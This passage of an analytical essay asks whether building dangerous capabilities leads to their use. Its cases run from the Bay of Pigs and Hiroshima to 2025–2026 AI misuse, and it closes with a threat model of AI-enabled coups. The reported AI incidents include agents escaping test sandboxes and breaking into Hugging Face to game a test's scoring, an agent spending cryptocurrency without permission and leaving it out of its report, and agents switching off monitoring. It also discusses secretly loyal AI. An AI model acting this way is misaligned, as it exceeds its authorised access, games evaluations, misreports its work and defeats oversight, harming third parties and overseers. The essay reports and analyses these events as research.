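The force grew mainly because the original method was failing. The CIA's first air drop over Cuba led to the capture and execution of an agent, and its boats could carry few supplies. Meanwhile, Castro was receiving Soviet-bloc weapons. According to *The CIA's Internal Probe of the Bay of Pigs Affair* (Warner, 1998), the agency kept enlarging the project as the prospect of a popular uprising faded. In the autumn the planners intended the strike force to help a struggling rebellion, but by spring there was no rebellion, so they hoped the landing would start one.

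This looks like escalation of commitment, but a government that badly wanted Castro gone might also have tried a bigger operation after a small one failed. Some of the pressure came from outside the CIA. According to *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, a teaching case, Eisenhower once told the project's leaders that if they didn't intend to go through with it, they should stop talking about it.

The CIA's earlier success in Guatemala also mattered. In 1954 it sent a small exile force into the country. Headquarters had nearly given up hope when the Guatemalan army turned on the president and he stepped down. Warner thinks CIA officers concluded from this that coups are chaotic and that detailed planning for the later stages is pointless. That is how path dependence would work, since one use made the next seem easier, although one lucky success was weak evidence that an operation in Cuba would succeed.

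### The disposal problem

John F. Kennedy inherited the force when he became president in January 1961. On 17 February Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's covert operations, sent him a memorandum arguing for a landing. Kirkpatrick reprints it, including a section on what would happen if Kennedy decided not to use the force.

Bissell wrote that the only alternative to using the force within four to six weeks was to dissolve it. He expected Latin American governments to take dissolution as a sign that the United States could not act decisively against Castro. The president of Guatemala, who had let the exiles train there, would be in a difficult position. The exiles would be "angry, disillusioned and aggressive" and would talk to the press, and Cuban opposition leaders would feel abandoned. Officials came to call this the disposal problem.

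Others in Washington also worried about calling off the operation. On 14 February, Adolf Berle, who led a task force on Latin America, wrote to the Secretary of State about a CIA paper on the dangers of doing so. According to a chronology reproduced by the A-Mark Foundation, Berle said the paper suggested that dismantling the operation might cause "explosions" in three or four Central American countries. Bissell said years later that the armed exiles might have tried to seize territory there.

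The cost model needs another term to represent this. So far the model has assumed that leaving a capability unused costs nothing, so an actor that has built one uses it whenever the occasion is worth more than the execution cost (v > E). If getting rid of the capability costs D, the actor will use it whenever

v − E > −D, or v > E − D.

If E is 20 and D is 15, the actor will use the capability on any occasion worth more than 5. If D is 25, the actor will use it even when the occasion is worth nothing.

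But using a capability does not always save the cost of disposal. If the operation has an even chance of failing, and failure leaves an equally large disposal problem, using the capability saves only 7.5 of the 15 on average, so the occasion has to be worth more than 12.5. In Cuba, failure made the problem worse. Castro captured nearly 1,200 of the exiles and released them in December 1962 in return for $53 million in food and medicine.

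Bissell's memorandum did not allow for this. It compared disbanding the force with a landing that would either topple Castro or leave a strong guerrilla army in the mountains. Bissell did not count the second outcome as a serious defeat. When the planners moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, they lost that fallback. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* reports that on 29 March Bissell told Kennedy that a failed landing there would mean withdrawing the whole force. Yet the official study group on the failure found that the belief that the men could become guerrillas had greatly influenced the decision to go ahead.

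Bissell, who was telling Kennedy what problems stopping would cause, also had a stake in the decision because he had driven the planning. The memorandum is good evidence that Kennedy heard the disposal argument, but weak evidence of how large the disposal problem was. The problem also grew while Kennedy was deciding, as the force more than doubled between 28 January, when he told the CIA to continue, and 6 April.

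### What Kennedy wanted

According to the State Department's summary, Kennedy was eager to see Castro overthrown and also wanted to avoid the embarrassment of disbanding the exiles and being accused of wasting perhaps the last good chance to keep Cuba from communism. Both were reasons to go ahead with the landing, so we cannot tell from his decision alone which mattered more.

Kennedy's government clearly didn't want Castro gone merely because it had an army of exiles. On 5 May 1961, after the exile force had been destroyed, the National Security Council agreed that American policy should still aim at Castro's downfall. The government had also pursued that aim by other means. The National Security Archive (2026) has posted a secret CIA report on the agency's plot with the Mafia to kill Castro before the landing. The agency paid for the plot out of the invasion budget.

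But wanting to remove Castro did not commit Kennedy to this landing or this date. On 18 February his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, proposed starting with a trade embargo, letting opposition build for several months, and only then sending in "Bissell's battalion". In a note to Kennedy quoted by the A-Mark Foundation, Bundy wrote that the president seemed to lean towards the view of Bissell's main opponent at the State Department.

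The state of the force made Bundy's plan harder to follow. On 11 March Bissell wrote that the CIA could not hold the force together beyond early April, because the volunteers' morale would not last, the rains were coming, and Guatemala wanted them out. Four days later, in *Revised Cuban Operation*, which proposed the Bay of Pigs, Bissell (1961) again gave demobilisation as the alternative. But he also had a reason to hurry that was unrelated to the exiles' condition. Cuba was about to receive jet aircraft and trained pilots, after which an exile army would have little chance.

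Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger recalled in *A Thousand Days* (1965) that the president thought it "much better to dump them in Cuba than in the United States". The remark suggests that the problem of what to do with the men influenced him. The force probably existed because of the wish to remove Castro, and the problem of what to do with it probably helps explain why Kennedy approved the landing that April despite doubting its prospects.

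Kennedy kept the right to cancel the invasion until 24 hours before the landing. If he did, the planners planned to divert the ships to an island off Puerto Rico or to American ports and tell the exiles that Castro had discovered the plan. On the eve of the landing, Kennedy called off the second air strike, which was supposed to destroy the rest of Castro's air force, but he let the men go ashore.

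During the missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy again had an invasion of Cuba ready, this time with more than 100,000 American troops, and again wanted Castro gone, but he did not invade. One difference is that regular soldiers can return to their bases, so cancelling left no disposal problem. A much bigger difference is that Soviet missiles were in Cuba and an invasion might have started a nuclear war, so this case cannot show how much disposal mattered.

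### The atomic bomb

The United States started building an atomic bomb because scientists feared that Germany would get one first. By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was far from having a working bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American test, but the United States continued the work. In August, American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

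Some historians think the project's momentum led to the bomb's use, because the project continued after the original reason for it had disappeared. Harry Truman had known almost nothing about the bomb before he became president in April 1945. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote in his memoirs, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), that Truman's decision was one of "noninterference", meaning he chose not to upset the existing plans.

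The project had also cost about $2 billion. In March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior official who became Secretary of State that July, warned President Roosevelt that the project would face relentless criticism if it failed. His worry resembles the experiment in which people chose to finish an aircraft that was already 90% complete. But a successful test would have shown that the money had produced a bomb, so the worry was a better reason to finish the weapon than to drop it on a city.

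The rival explanation is that leaders used the bomb because it served their war aims. American officials had discussed Japanese targets long before Germany's defeat. In May 1943 a committee overseeing the project considered the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, as a first target. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that the bomb might "perhaps, after mature consideration" be used against Japan. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, wrote in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947) that he had never heard a responsible member of the government suggest not using it in the war.

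By the summer of 1945, American leaders wanted Japan to surrender unconditionally without an invasion, which they had scheduled for November. Some historians, notably Gar Alperovitz, think they also wanted to impress the Soviet Union. American leaders had already accepted the mass killing of civilians. In March their bombers had burned down much of Tokyo in one night and killed roughly 100,000 people, so dropping an atomic bomb did not break a rule they had been following.

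J. Samuel Walker combines the two explanations in *Prompt and Utter Destruction* (1997). He thinks the wish to end the war as early as possible mattered most, but he also cites the need to justify the project's cost and the lack of any strong reason not to use the bomb. Momentum may have had its effect through this last factor, because when everyone expects to use a weapon, only those who want to stop have to argue their case.

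Officials could change the plan when they tried. Stimson removed Kyoto from the target list, although Groves wanted to bomb it. A committee briefly considered demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese first, and in June a panel of scientists reported that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

The evidence for momentum is stronger for the second bomb than for the first. The air force had orders, dated 25 July, to drop the first bomb after about 3 August and further bombs as soon as they were ready. Bombing Nagasaki therefore required no new decision from Truman, and the crew bombed it three days after Hiroshima, before Japan's leaders had agreed on a response. On 10 August, when Groves expected to have another bomb ready within about a week, Truman ordered the military not to drop it without his express authority. The United States did not drop a third bomb, and Japan surrendered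 days later.

The people who built the first atomic bombs expected to use them in a war already under way, so 1945 is a clear case of a capability built in anticipation of its use. When the Korean War began in 1950, Truman had nearly 300 atomic bombs but did not use them. He had to consider the Soviet Union's own bomb, his allies' objections, and the need to keep weapons back for a war in Europe.

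### Submarines, bombers and gas

Jeffrey Legro made a more systematic comparison in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995). He studied three methods of fighting that governments said they wanted to avoid at the start of the Second World War: sinking merchant ships without warning, bombing cities and using poison gas. Treaties or public promises covered all three, and each side feared that the other would retaliate. Restraint in sinking ships and bombing cities broke down within about a year, but restraint in using gas held throughout the war in Europe.

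Legro attributes the difference to military culture, meaning each service's beliefs about the right way to fight. These beliefs affected which weapons a service trained with, what it told political leaders, and how it reacted to accidents. Officers in a service that favoured the forbidden method kept asking for exceptions and treated the other side's mistakes as a reason to drop the rules, while a service that disliked the method had little reason to do either.

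Britain and Germany each began the Second World War with roughly 60 submarines. The German navy saw them as a weapon against trade. Hitler first ordered it to follow the rules limiting attacks on merchant ships, partly because he hoped for peace with Britain, but on the first day of the war with Britain a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia* against orders. German admirals pressed him to relax the rules one by one, and by August 1940 their submarines were allowed to sink almost any ship around Britain. The Royal Navy built its plans around battleships, and its submarines kept to the rules for longer.

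The number of submarines did not determine how each navy used them. Culture may explain the difference, but so may the targets available to each side. Britain depended on imported food and fuel, so German submarines had plenty of valuable targets. Germany had far fewer merchant ships at sea, and the Royal Navy could stop most of them with surface ships. Even a British admiral who favored submarines would have gained less than a German one by breaking the rules.

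The positions were reversed with bombing. The Royal Air Force had argued since the 1920s that bombers could win a war by attacking an enemy's industry and morale, while the German air force concentrated on supporting the army. German aircraft had devastated Warsaw and Rotterdam, but in support of ground attacks. In May 1940 Britain began bombing industrial targets in Germany. That August some German crews bombed London, apparently by mistake, and Britain replied by bombing Berlin. Hitler then ordered mass attacks on London.

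Legro's explanation is easier to test here because it predicts that Britain would start a bombing campaign away from the battlefield first, though many people in Britain expected Germany to. But Germany had just overrun the Low Countries, Britain was losing in France, and bombers were one of the few ways Britain could hit back.

Britain and Germany both had large stocks of gas. Their armies mostly regarded it as a nuisance that depended on the wind and slowed their own troops, so they had done little to plan for its use. Even so, British generals considered using it on the beaches if Germany invaded in 1940. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether to use gas against Germany. They advised against it, and he complained that he could not take on "the parsons and the warriors" at the same time.

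The rival explanation is deterrence. Churchill warned in 1942 that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would drop it on German cities. German leaders wrongly suspected that the Allies also had nerve gas. Both sides did plan around other weapons because gas was not in use, but neither could be sure that starting gas warfare would leave it better off. Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan's use of it in China fit this explanation, because neither victim could retaliate in kind.

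Legro answers that leaders also feared retaliation against their cities and shipping, but this fear did not preserve restraint. This is a good objection to the idea that fear of retaliation is always enough, but it does not rule out deterrence for gas. If gas offered little that high explosive could not do, even a modest fear of retaliation might have been enough to prevent its use. The British chiefs' advice in 1944 combined both arguments, since they doubted that gas would be decisive and expected Germany to retaliate.

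Deterrence is a weaker explanation for why the United States did not use gas in the Pacific. By 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate, and American officers had proposed using gas against Japanese troops dug into islands. Roosevelt had condemned gas and promised not to use it first, so his opposition may explain the restraint better than either military culture or deterrence.

If Legro is right, large stocks of a weapon can go unused for years when the people who would use it do not want to. But his explanation also raises the problem of anticipation within a single service. An air force that believes in bombing cities will ask for heavy bombers, train crews to fly them, and urge ministers to send them, so its beliefs explain both why it has the bombers and why they are used. Having the bombers still mattered, because in May 1940 ministers who wanted to strike Germany could do so only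 with the aircraft they had.

### Plans that nobody carried out

In 1930 the US Army and Navy approved War Plan Red, a plan for war with the British Empire. American forces would seize the Canadian port of Halifax to cut Canada off from Britain, then advance across the border. Canada had drafted its own plan in 1921 for raids deep into the northern United States to delay an American invasion. It abandoned the plan at the end of the 1920s, and neither country attacked the other.

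War Plan Red shows that officers can write an aggressive plan without making their government aggressive. It is much weaker evidence about whether governments resist temptation, because the United States had very little to gain from attacking Canada. The plan also took only some staff time. The United States never assembled an invasion force, which would have been very expensive and might have alarmed Canada into arming.

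The same planners prepared War Plan Orange for a war with Japan. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, the United States fought its way across the Pacific in broadly the way they had envisaged. Orange, unlike Red, was used because of the quarrel between the United States and Japan. In 1930, an American planner trying to predict which plan his government would use could have learnt more from the diplomats than from the plans.

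Planning can also reveal that an operation is a bad idea. In May 1945 Churchill asked his staff to study an attack on Soviet forces in Germany, meant to force Stalin to accept a fair settlement for Poland. The staff named it Operation Unthinkable and assumed that 47 British and American divisions would attack on 1 July, perhaps with rearmed German troops. They found that the Soviet Union had far larger forces and that a quick success would not settle anything if Stalin chose to keep fighting. In June the chiefs of staff concluded that the attack would commit Britain to a long war against heavy odds. Churchill then asked them how to defend Britain if the Soviet army advanced to the Channel.

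Churchill wanted the plan because he was already considering force, so this is a case of anticipation, though the operation was never carried out. The planners had no stake in the operation and no force waiting for orders, so they could, without losing their jobs, report that it would probably fail. At the CIA in 1961, the people who judged the exiles' chances were also running the project. Kirkpatrick concluded that the agency had become too wrapped up in the operation to appraise it realistically.

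### Why nobody knows what share of plans governments use

Nobody can say, even roughly, what share of their war plans governments carry out, mainly because nobody has a full list of plans. Writing a plan would look dangerous if the share were half, but harmless if it were one in a thousand. Governments keep plans secret and destroy many of them. The United States declassified War Plan Red in 1974, more than 40 years after approving it, and Britain released the file on Operation Unthinkable only in 1998. Even the record of a famous operation can nearly disappear. The National Security Archive reports that the director of the CIA burned most of the 20 copies of Kirkpatrick's survey of the Bay of Pigs operation.

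Historians would also have to decide what counts as one plan. France went to war in 1914 with Plan XVII, the seventeenth in a series its staff had been revising since the 1870s. France carried out one plan in 17, or about 6%, if each version counts separately, and 100% if they are all versions of a single plan for war with Germany. The CIA's project for Cuba could likewise count as one plan that went ahead, or as several, all of which Kennedy sent back for changes except the last, which he approved.

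It can be just as hard to say whether a government has carried out a plan. American commanders in the Pacific followed the general idea of War Plan Orange, but many of the details had changed. The Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs without the air strikes their planners had counted on.

A reliable percentage would still not show whether planning makes attacks more likely. Suppose governments write 1,000 plans and carry out ten, a rate of 1%. Planning doubled the number of attacks if governments would have launched only five of them without a plan, but added none if they would have launched all ten anyway. To find out which happened, historians would need to know how often similar governments with similar quarrels attacked without a plan. That comparison is hard to make because by the twentieth century most major powers had plans for fighting every likely enemy.

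## What has happened to capabilities that AI developers built

AI developers mostly sell help with programming, research and office work, and their models' dangerous abilities are often the same ones that make them useful for this work. For example, a model that can find mistakes in a program can also find the ones that would let a thief into a bank's computers. The best-documented harmful uses date from late 2025 and 2026, and much of the information about them comes from the developers.

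### Outsiders

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, noticed that hackers were using its programming tool, Claude Code, for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

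The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to breaking in. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Honest testers do much the same things with the system owner's permission, so the hackers could use Claude Code for espionage with little modification.

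If people did only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could in principle attack five to ten times as many targets. The real gain was probably smaller because the hackers had to check Claude's claims, which were often exaggerated and sometimes made up. Anthropic could also see only the work that passed through Claude, so its estimate would leave out any hours the hackers spent working elsewhere and understate their share.

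The state-sponsored hackers would presumably have spied on someone without Claude, but Anthropic does not estimate how many of the 30 organisations they would have left alone. In the cost model, the hackers paid nothing towards building the capability, and Claude lowered their execution cost. The extra attacks should therefore be on targets that were previously not worth a skilled person's time.

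By September 2026 this way of working had spread to other kinds of attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, stole data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. One attacker used a stolen access key for an AI service for about three weeks, and so did not pay for the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* adds that people had tried to use Claude for state surveillance, weapons software and biological research.

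Anthropic concludes that AI has removed much of the gap in labour and tools between state services and lone operators. If so, some of the misuse comes from people who could not have managed it before, and the objection that they would have done it anyway is much weaker for them.

Anthropic says it builds such models because the same abilities that allow misuse also make Claude crucial for defence, and its investigators used Claude to analyse the data from the 2025 campaign. Van Evera's distinction between fortifications and forces built for attack is little help here, because one model can serve as both. The important question is whether defenders gain more than attackers, and one investigation by a company that sells the model is not enough to show that they do or don't.

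### Governments and the developers' own rules

AI developers have loosened their rules on what government customers may do with their models. Until January 2024 OpenAI banned the use of its models for "military and warfare". It then dropped that phrase but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. In June 2024 Anthropic said that selected government agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, though still not to design weapons. Google's AI principles had included a pledge since 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks internationally accepted norms. Google removed that pledge in February 2025.

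Changing a rule harms nobody by itself, but it changes what counts as misuse. If an army had used ChatGPT to plan its supply convoys in 2023, OpenAI would not have approved that purpose. A year later, the same use of the same software could have been within the rules. A count of misuse could therefore fall because developers had approved more uses.

OpenAI had its models before it dropped the ban, which is consistent with the idea that organisations look for new uses for what they have built. The timing is also consistent with ordinary commercial growth, in which a company that has won over consumers then seeks bigger customers.

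Anthropic kept some limits on how Claude could be used and ended up in court over them. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. In later negotiations, which failed, the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States.

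In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used two laws to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", so that his department could stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal court in California struck down one declaration because, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it found that the government was unconstitutionally retaliating against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

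The appeals court relied partly on evidence of refusals. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. The department feared that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the majority thought Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain the department even if the company could not access the model afterwards. A customer can therefore see a limit that a developer trained into a model to prevent misuse as a defect.

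Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

News reports link Claude to two military campaigns. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites Al Jazeera as reporting that Claude was used in the January 2026 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the department also used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Neither use necessarily crossed the two limits Anthropic had set, because Claude could support an operation without running an autonomous weapon.

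Whether crossing those limits would be misuse depends on whose approval counts. The department could order a lawful operation that Anthropic had never agreed to support. Anthropic would regard that as misuse of its model, while the department would say that a contractor should not decide which lawful orders to carry out.

The terms had some effect. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said in November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". But enforcing the limits was expensive for Anthropic, which says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The department can look for another supplier, so it had the leverage, whereas the supplier had it in the case of South Korea's plutonium plant. Other developers deciding what limits to set will have noticed the cost to Anthropic.

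### The systems themselves

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, could find and exploit faults in software. Some of the agents got out of the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (IBTimes UK) reports that the agents were active on Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, and that the company recovered records of about 17,600 actions. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected with tests of this kind. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they also got into four other public services.

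Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation in August and thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. It estimated that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. On either account, the agents attacked in order to do well in the test, and nobody at OpenAI stood to gain from the attack.

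In its report, also from August, OpenAI traced most of the activity to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. According to Inc. Russia's summary, OpenAI blamed an unusual combination of the test conditions, the model's persistence and the way the agents interacted. The agents' task was close to impossible.

Other developers have had similar incidents. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also found its AI systems hacking into places they shouldn't have.

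On 20 September, another OpenAI agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. California's attorney general, who sued the company in November, says that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the training run continued for two more hours before staff stepped in. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a smaller episode, in which a research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report.

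Misuse by a person begins with a decision to do harm or to exceed one's authority. OpenAI's staff decided to run a test, so none of this was misuse by a person. Developers may be to blame if a system gets out of a badly built test environment, but they have not directed it to harm anyone.

The difference affects what would prevent a repeat. Background checks and terms of use work on people, who can be dismissed or prosecuted. For an AI agent, the remedies are better isolation, closer monitoring and perhaps a different way of training the model.

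People can still be responsible for an attack that nobody ordered. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed safeguards for testing and used an environment with known kinds of weakness. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". The attack could have been both foreseeable and undirected. OpenAI also says that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found. No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

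In one respect, the attack is unusually clear evidence on whether building a capability causes harm. Anticipation cannot explain it, since nobody suggests that OpenAI built the models in order to break into Hugging Face. The attack required agents that were good at hacking, but it also required the faulty test environment. A developer with the same models and better isolation might have had no attack.

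### Staff and leaders

Two cases at OpenAI involve the company's own people, and neither shows anybody turning a dangerous model capability against the public.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer. The Department of Justice alleges in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) that he hid a recorder in a conference room where executives discussed confidential research and dealings with governments. His lawyer denies any foreign subterfuge, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026), and OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

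AI played a small part in the alleged offence. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* describes chatbot queries about building the recorder, sent from an account associated with the employee's wife. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool meant for OpenAI employees to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. If the allegations are true, he abused his insider access, but his target was his employer, and covert recording of meetings predates chatbots.

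The case is better evidence about how easily an insider might reach something worse. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that anyone at OpenAI who could access its code could see the technical details of many company projects. As with the laboratories that keep anthrax, the risk depends partly on how many people have access. OpenAI replies that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working.

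The other case involves use by management. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays one unnamed source's claim that OpenAI's security team uses ChatGPT to trace leaks to the press. According to the source, the team gives it a news article, and it searches internal documents and employees' messages for people who had the information. Nobody outside the company knows whether this has caught anyone. If the report is true, OpenAI has repurposed a product built for general use to investigate its own workers. This is not necessarily misuse, because employers often investigate leaks.

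The shortage of clear cases is weak evidence that developers' own people behave well. Anthropic's threat reports describe outside groups, so they would not normally include misuse by its own staff. This gap in reporting is most serious for leaders, who would be the ones using AI in an AI-enabled coup and who can influence what their company records and publishes.

### Capabilities that developers held back

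Developers have also limited who can use some of their models. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities, and OpenAI restricted the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. There were later reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had been delayed, but Inc. Russia notes that OpenAI has not confirmed that the delay is connected to the security incidents.

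Restricting access may have reduced misuse by customers. The attackers that Anthropic described in September used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on their output). It says that safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to do harmful cyber work.

But a model that few people use will produce few cases of misuse even if its safeguards do nothing. Suppose Anthropic describes 50 cases of misuse, and restricted models account for 2% of all use. If misusers were as likely as anyone else to use those models, we would expect one of the 50 cases to involve them, and there would be about a 36% chance that none did. To show that the safeguards work, Anthropic would have to compare each model's misuse with its total use.

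A developer that decides not to release a model still has it, and its staff can go on testing it or using it for research, whereas War Plan Red lay unused in a filing cabinet. A model that OpenAI had not released was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. One of the models in Anthropic's July disclosure was Mythos 5, from the same family as the restricted Preview. Keeping a model from customers does not stop agents from escaping during tests, when developers often switch safeguards off to see what the model can do.

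A restriction can also be temporary. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* mentions that OpenAI opened its GPT-6 Cyber model to customers of a programme called Daybreak Red, after the model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser. Finding those flaws before criminals do is useful. A model like this is unlikely to stay restricted for long, because people who could use it well will ask for it and the company has already paid to build it.

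### Why the reports give no rate

Developers now publish many figures on misuse and loss of control, but none is an estimate of the probability that a capability will cause harm.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 832 | Accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, March 2025 to March 2026 | Accounts it did not detect, and how many people were behind the ones it did |
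| 27 | Losses of control that OpenAI had made public by mid-November 2026, by California's count | More than 50 others that, according to the state, OpenAI told investigators about |
| More than 80 | Losses of control during testing that OpenAI admitted to the state, as the complaint has it | Any that OpenAI missed, and all the tests in which nothing went wrong |
| More than 100 | Organisations that OpenAI told about unauthorised agent activity | How much harm each of them suffered |

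The first row comes from Anthropic's analysis of the banned accounts, and the last from Reuters, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

The published figures do not include the total number of test runs, so the rate of losses of control cannot be estimated from them. Eighty losses in 1,000 runs would be about one in 12, which would be alarming, while eighty in ten million would be one in 125,000.

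The counts also depend on how hard a developer looks for misuse. Suppose one company has 1,000 customers who misuse its model and catches 80% of them, while another has 4,000 and catches 10%. The first reports 800 cases and the second reports 400. For the same reason, a year-to-year rise in reported cases may reflect more misuse or better detection. Agents can also interfere with the counting. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI had discovered in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

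Developers also choose which cases of misuse to publish. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. They therefore show what determined attackers can do with Claude, but not what most misuse looks like.

It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident, five if each of the other services counts separately, or 700 if each agent does. Some of the 832 banned accounts may have belonged to the same people.

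Outsiders with access to a developer's records could do better. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI has agreed to let METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations study its internal systems, including experimental models and monitoring tools. OpenAI can still withhold material, and Apollo will see only models and training periods agreed in advance. To estimate a rate, the researchers would need to pick test runs at random and check each one themselves. They still would not know how much of the misuse by customers would have happened anyway with another tool.

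## How far the evidence applies to AI developers

The misuse that AI developers have reported so far mostly involves hackers, and the worst accidents involve AI agents that escaped from tests. The most serious warnings, however, are that the developers' own leaders, or the governments they supply, could use advanced AI to seize power. Nothing that has happened yet can test those warnings, so they have to be judged on their reasoning and on how closely AI developers resemble the armies, police forces and laboratories that built dangerous capabilities before them.

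### How a few people could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the case for concern in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks useful for taking power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

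Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson explains that plotters try to convince the rest of the army that they have already won. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most follow whoever seems to be winning. A tenth of an army can take over if it seizes the radio station and no other commander speaks up. But that is still a lot of people, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plot.

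Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors that could remove this obstacle:

- AI systems that replace soldiers, officials or engineers could be openly loyal to one leader, and would not refuse an order as a human might.
- AI systems could be secretly loyal to someone while appearing to serve the institution that uses them. Once one generation of AI had such a loyalty, it could build the same loyalty into the next.
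- A few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's, and use it to hack military systems, build weapons in secret or outmanoeuvre their opponents.

Nobody has to plan a coup at the start for this to happen. A president has ordinary reasons to want drones that obey the commander-in-chief, and a chief executive has ordinary reasons to want an AI engineer that does as it is told. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains an AI engineer to follow any legal instruction. Some staff want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but management argues that this would slow down the work. If an executive later asked the AI engineer to build a secret loyalty into the company's next model, it would comply, because doing so is unethical but not illegal.

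Precautions against misuse can also concentrate access to a dangerous capability. A developer may withhold its strongest model from the public, and then from most of its staff, because criminals could misuse it. If the chief executive can demand an exemption, he ends up with a tool that nobody else has.

The last step is opportunism, as Forethought suggests that many people who would seize power would do so only if they found themselves in a position to. This applies the claim that having the means makes misuse more likely to seizing power, and the cost model shows why AI might matter more here than an ordinary army does. Suppose a general values ruling the country at 500, but the effort and risk of a coup with human soldiers come to 600. He stays loyal. If robot soldiers already obey him, the effort and risk might fall to 100, and he acts, although he is no more ambitious than before. In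 the earlier example of a large war, owning an army made little difference because most of the effort and risk lay in the fighting, whereas loyal AI would reduce the effort and risk of carrying out the coup itself.

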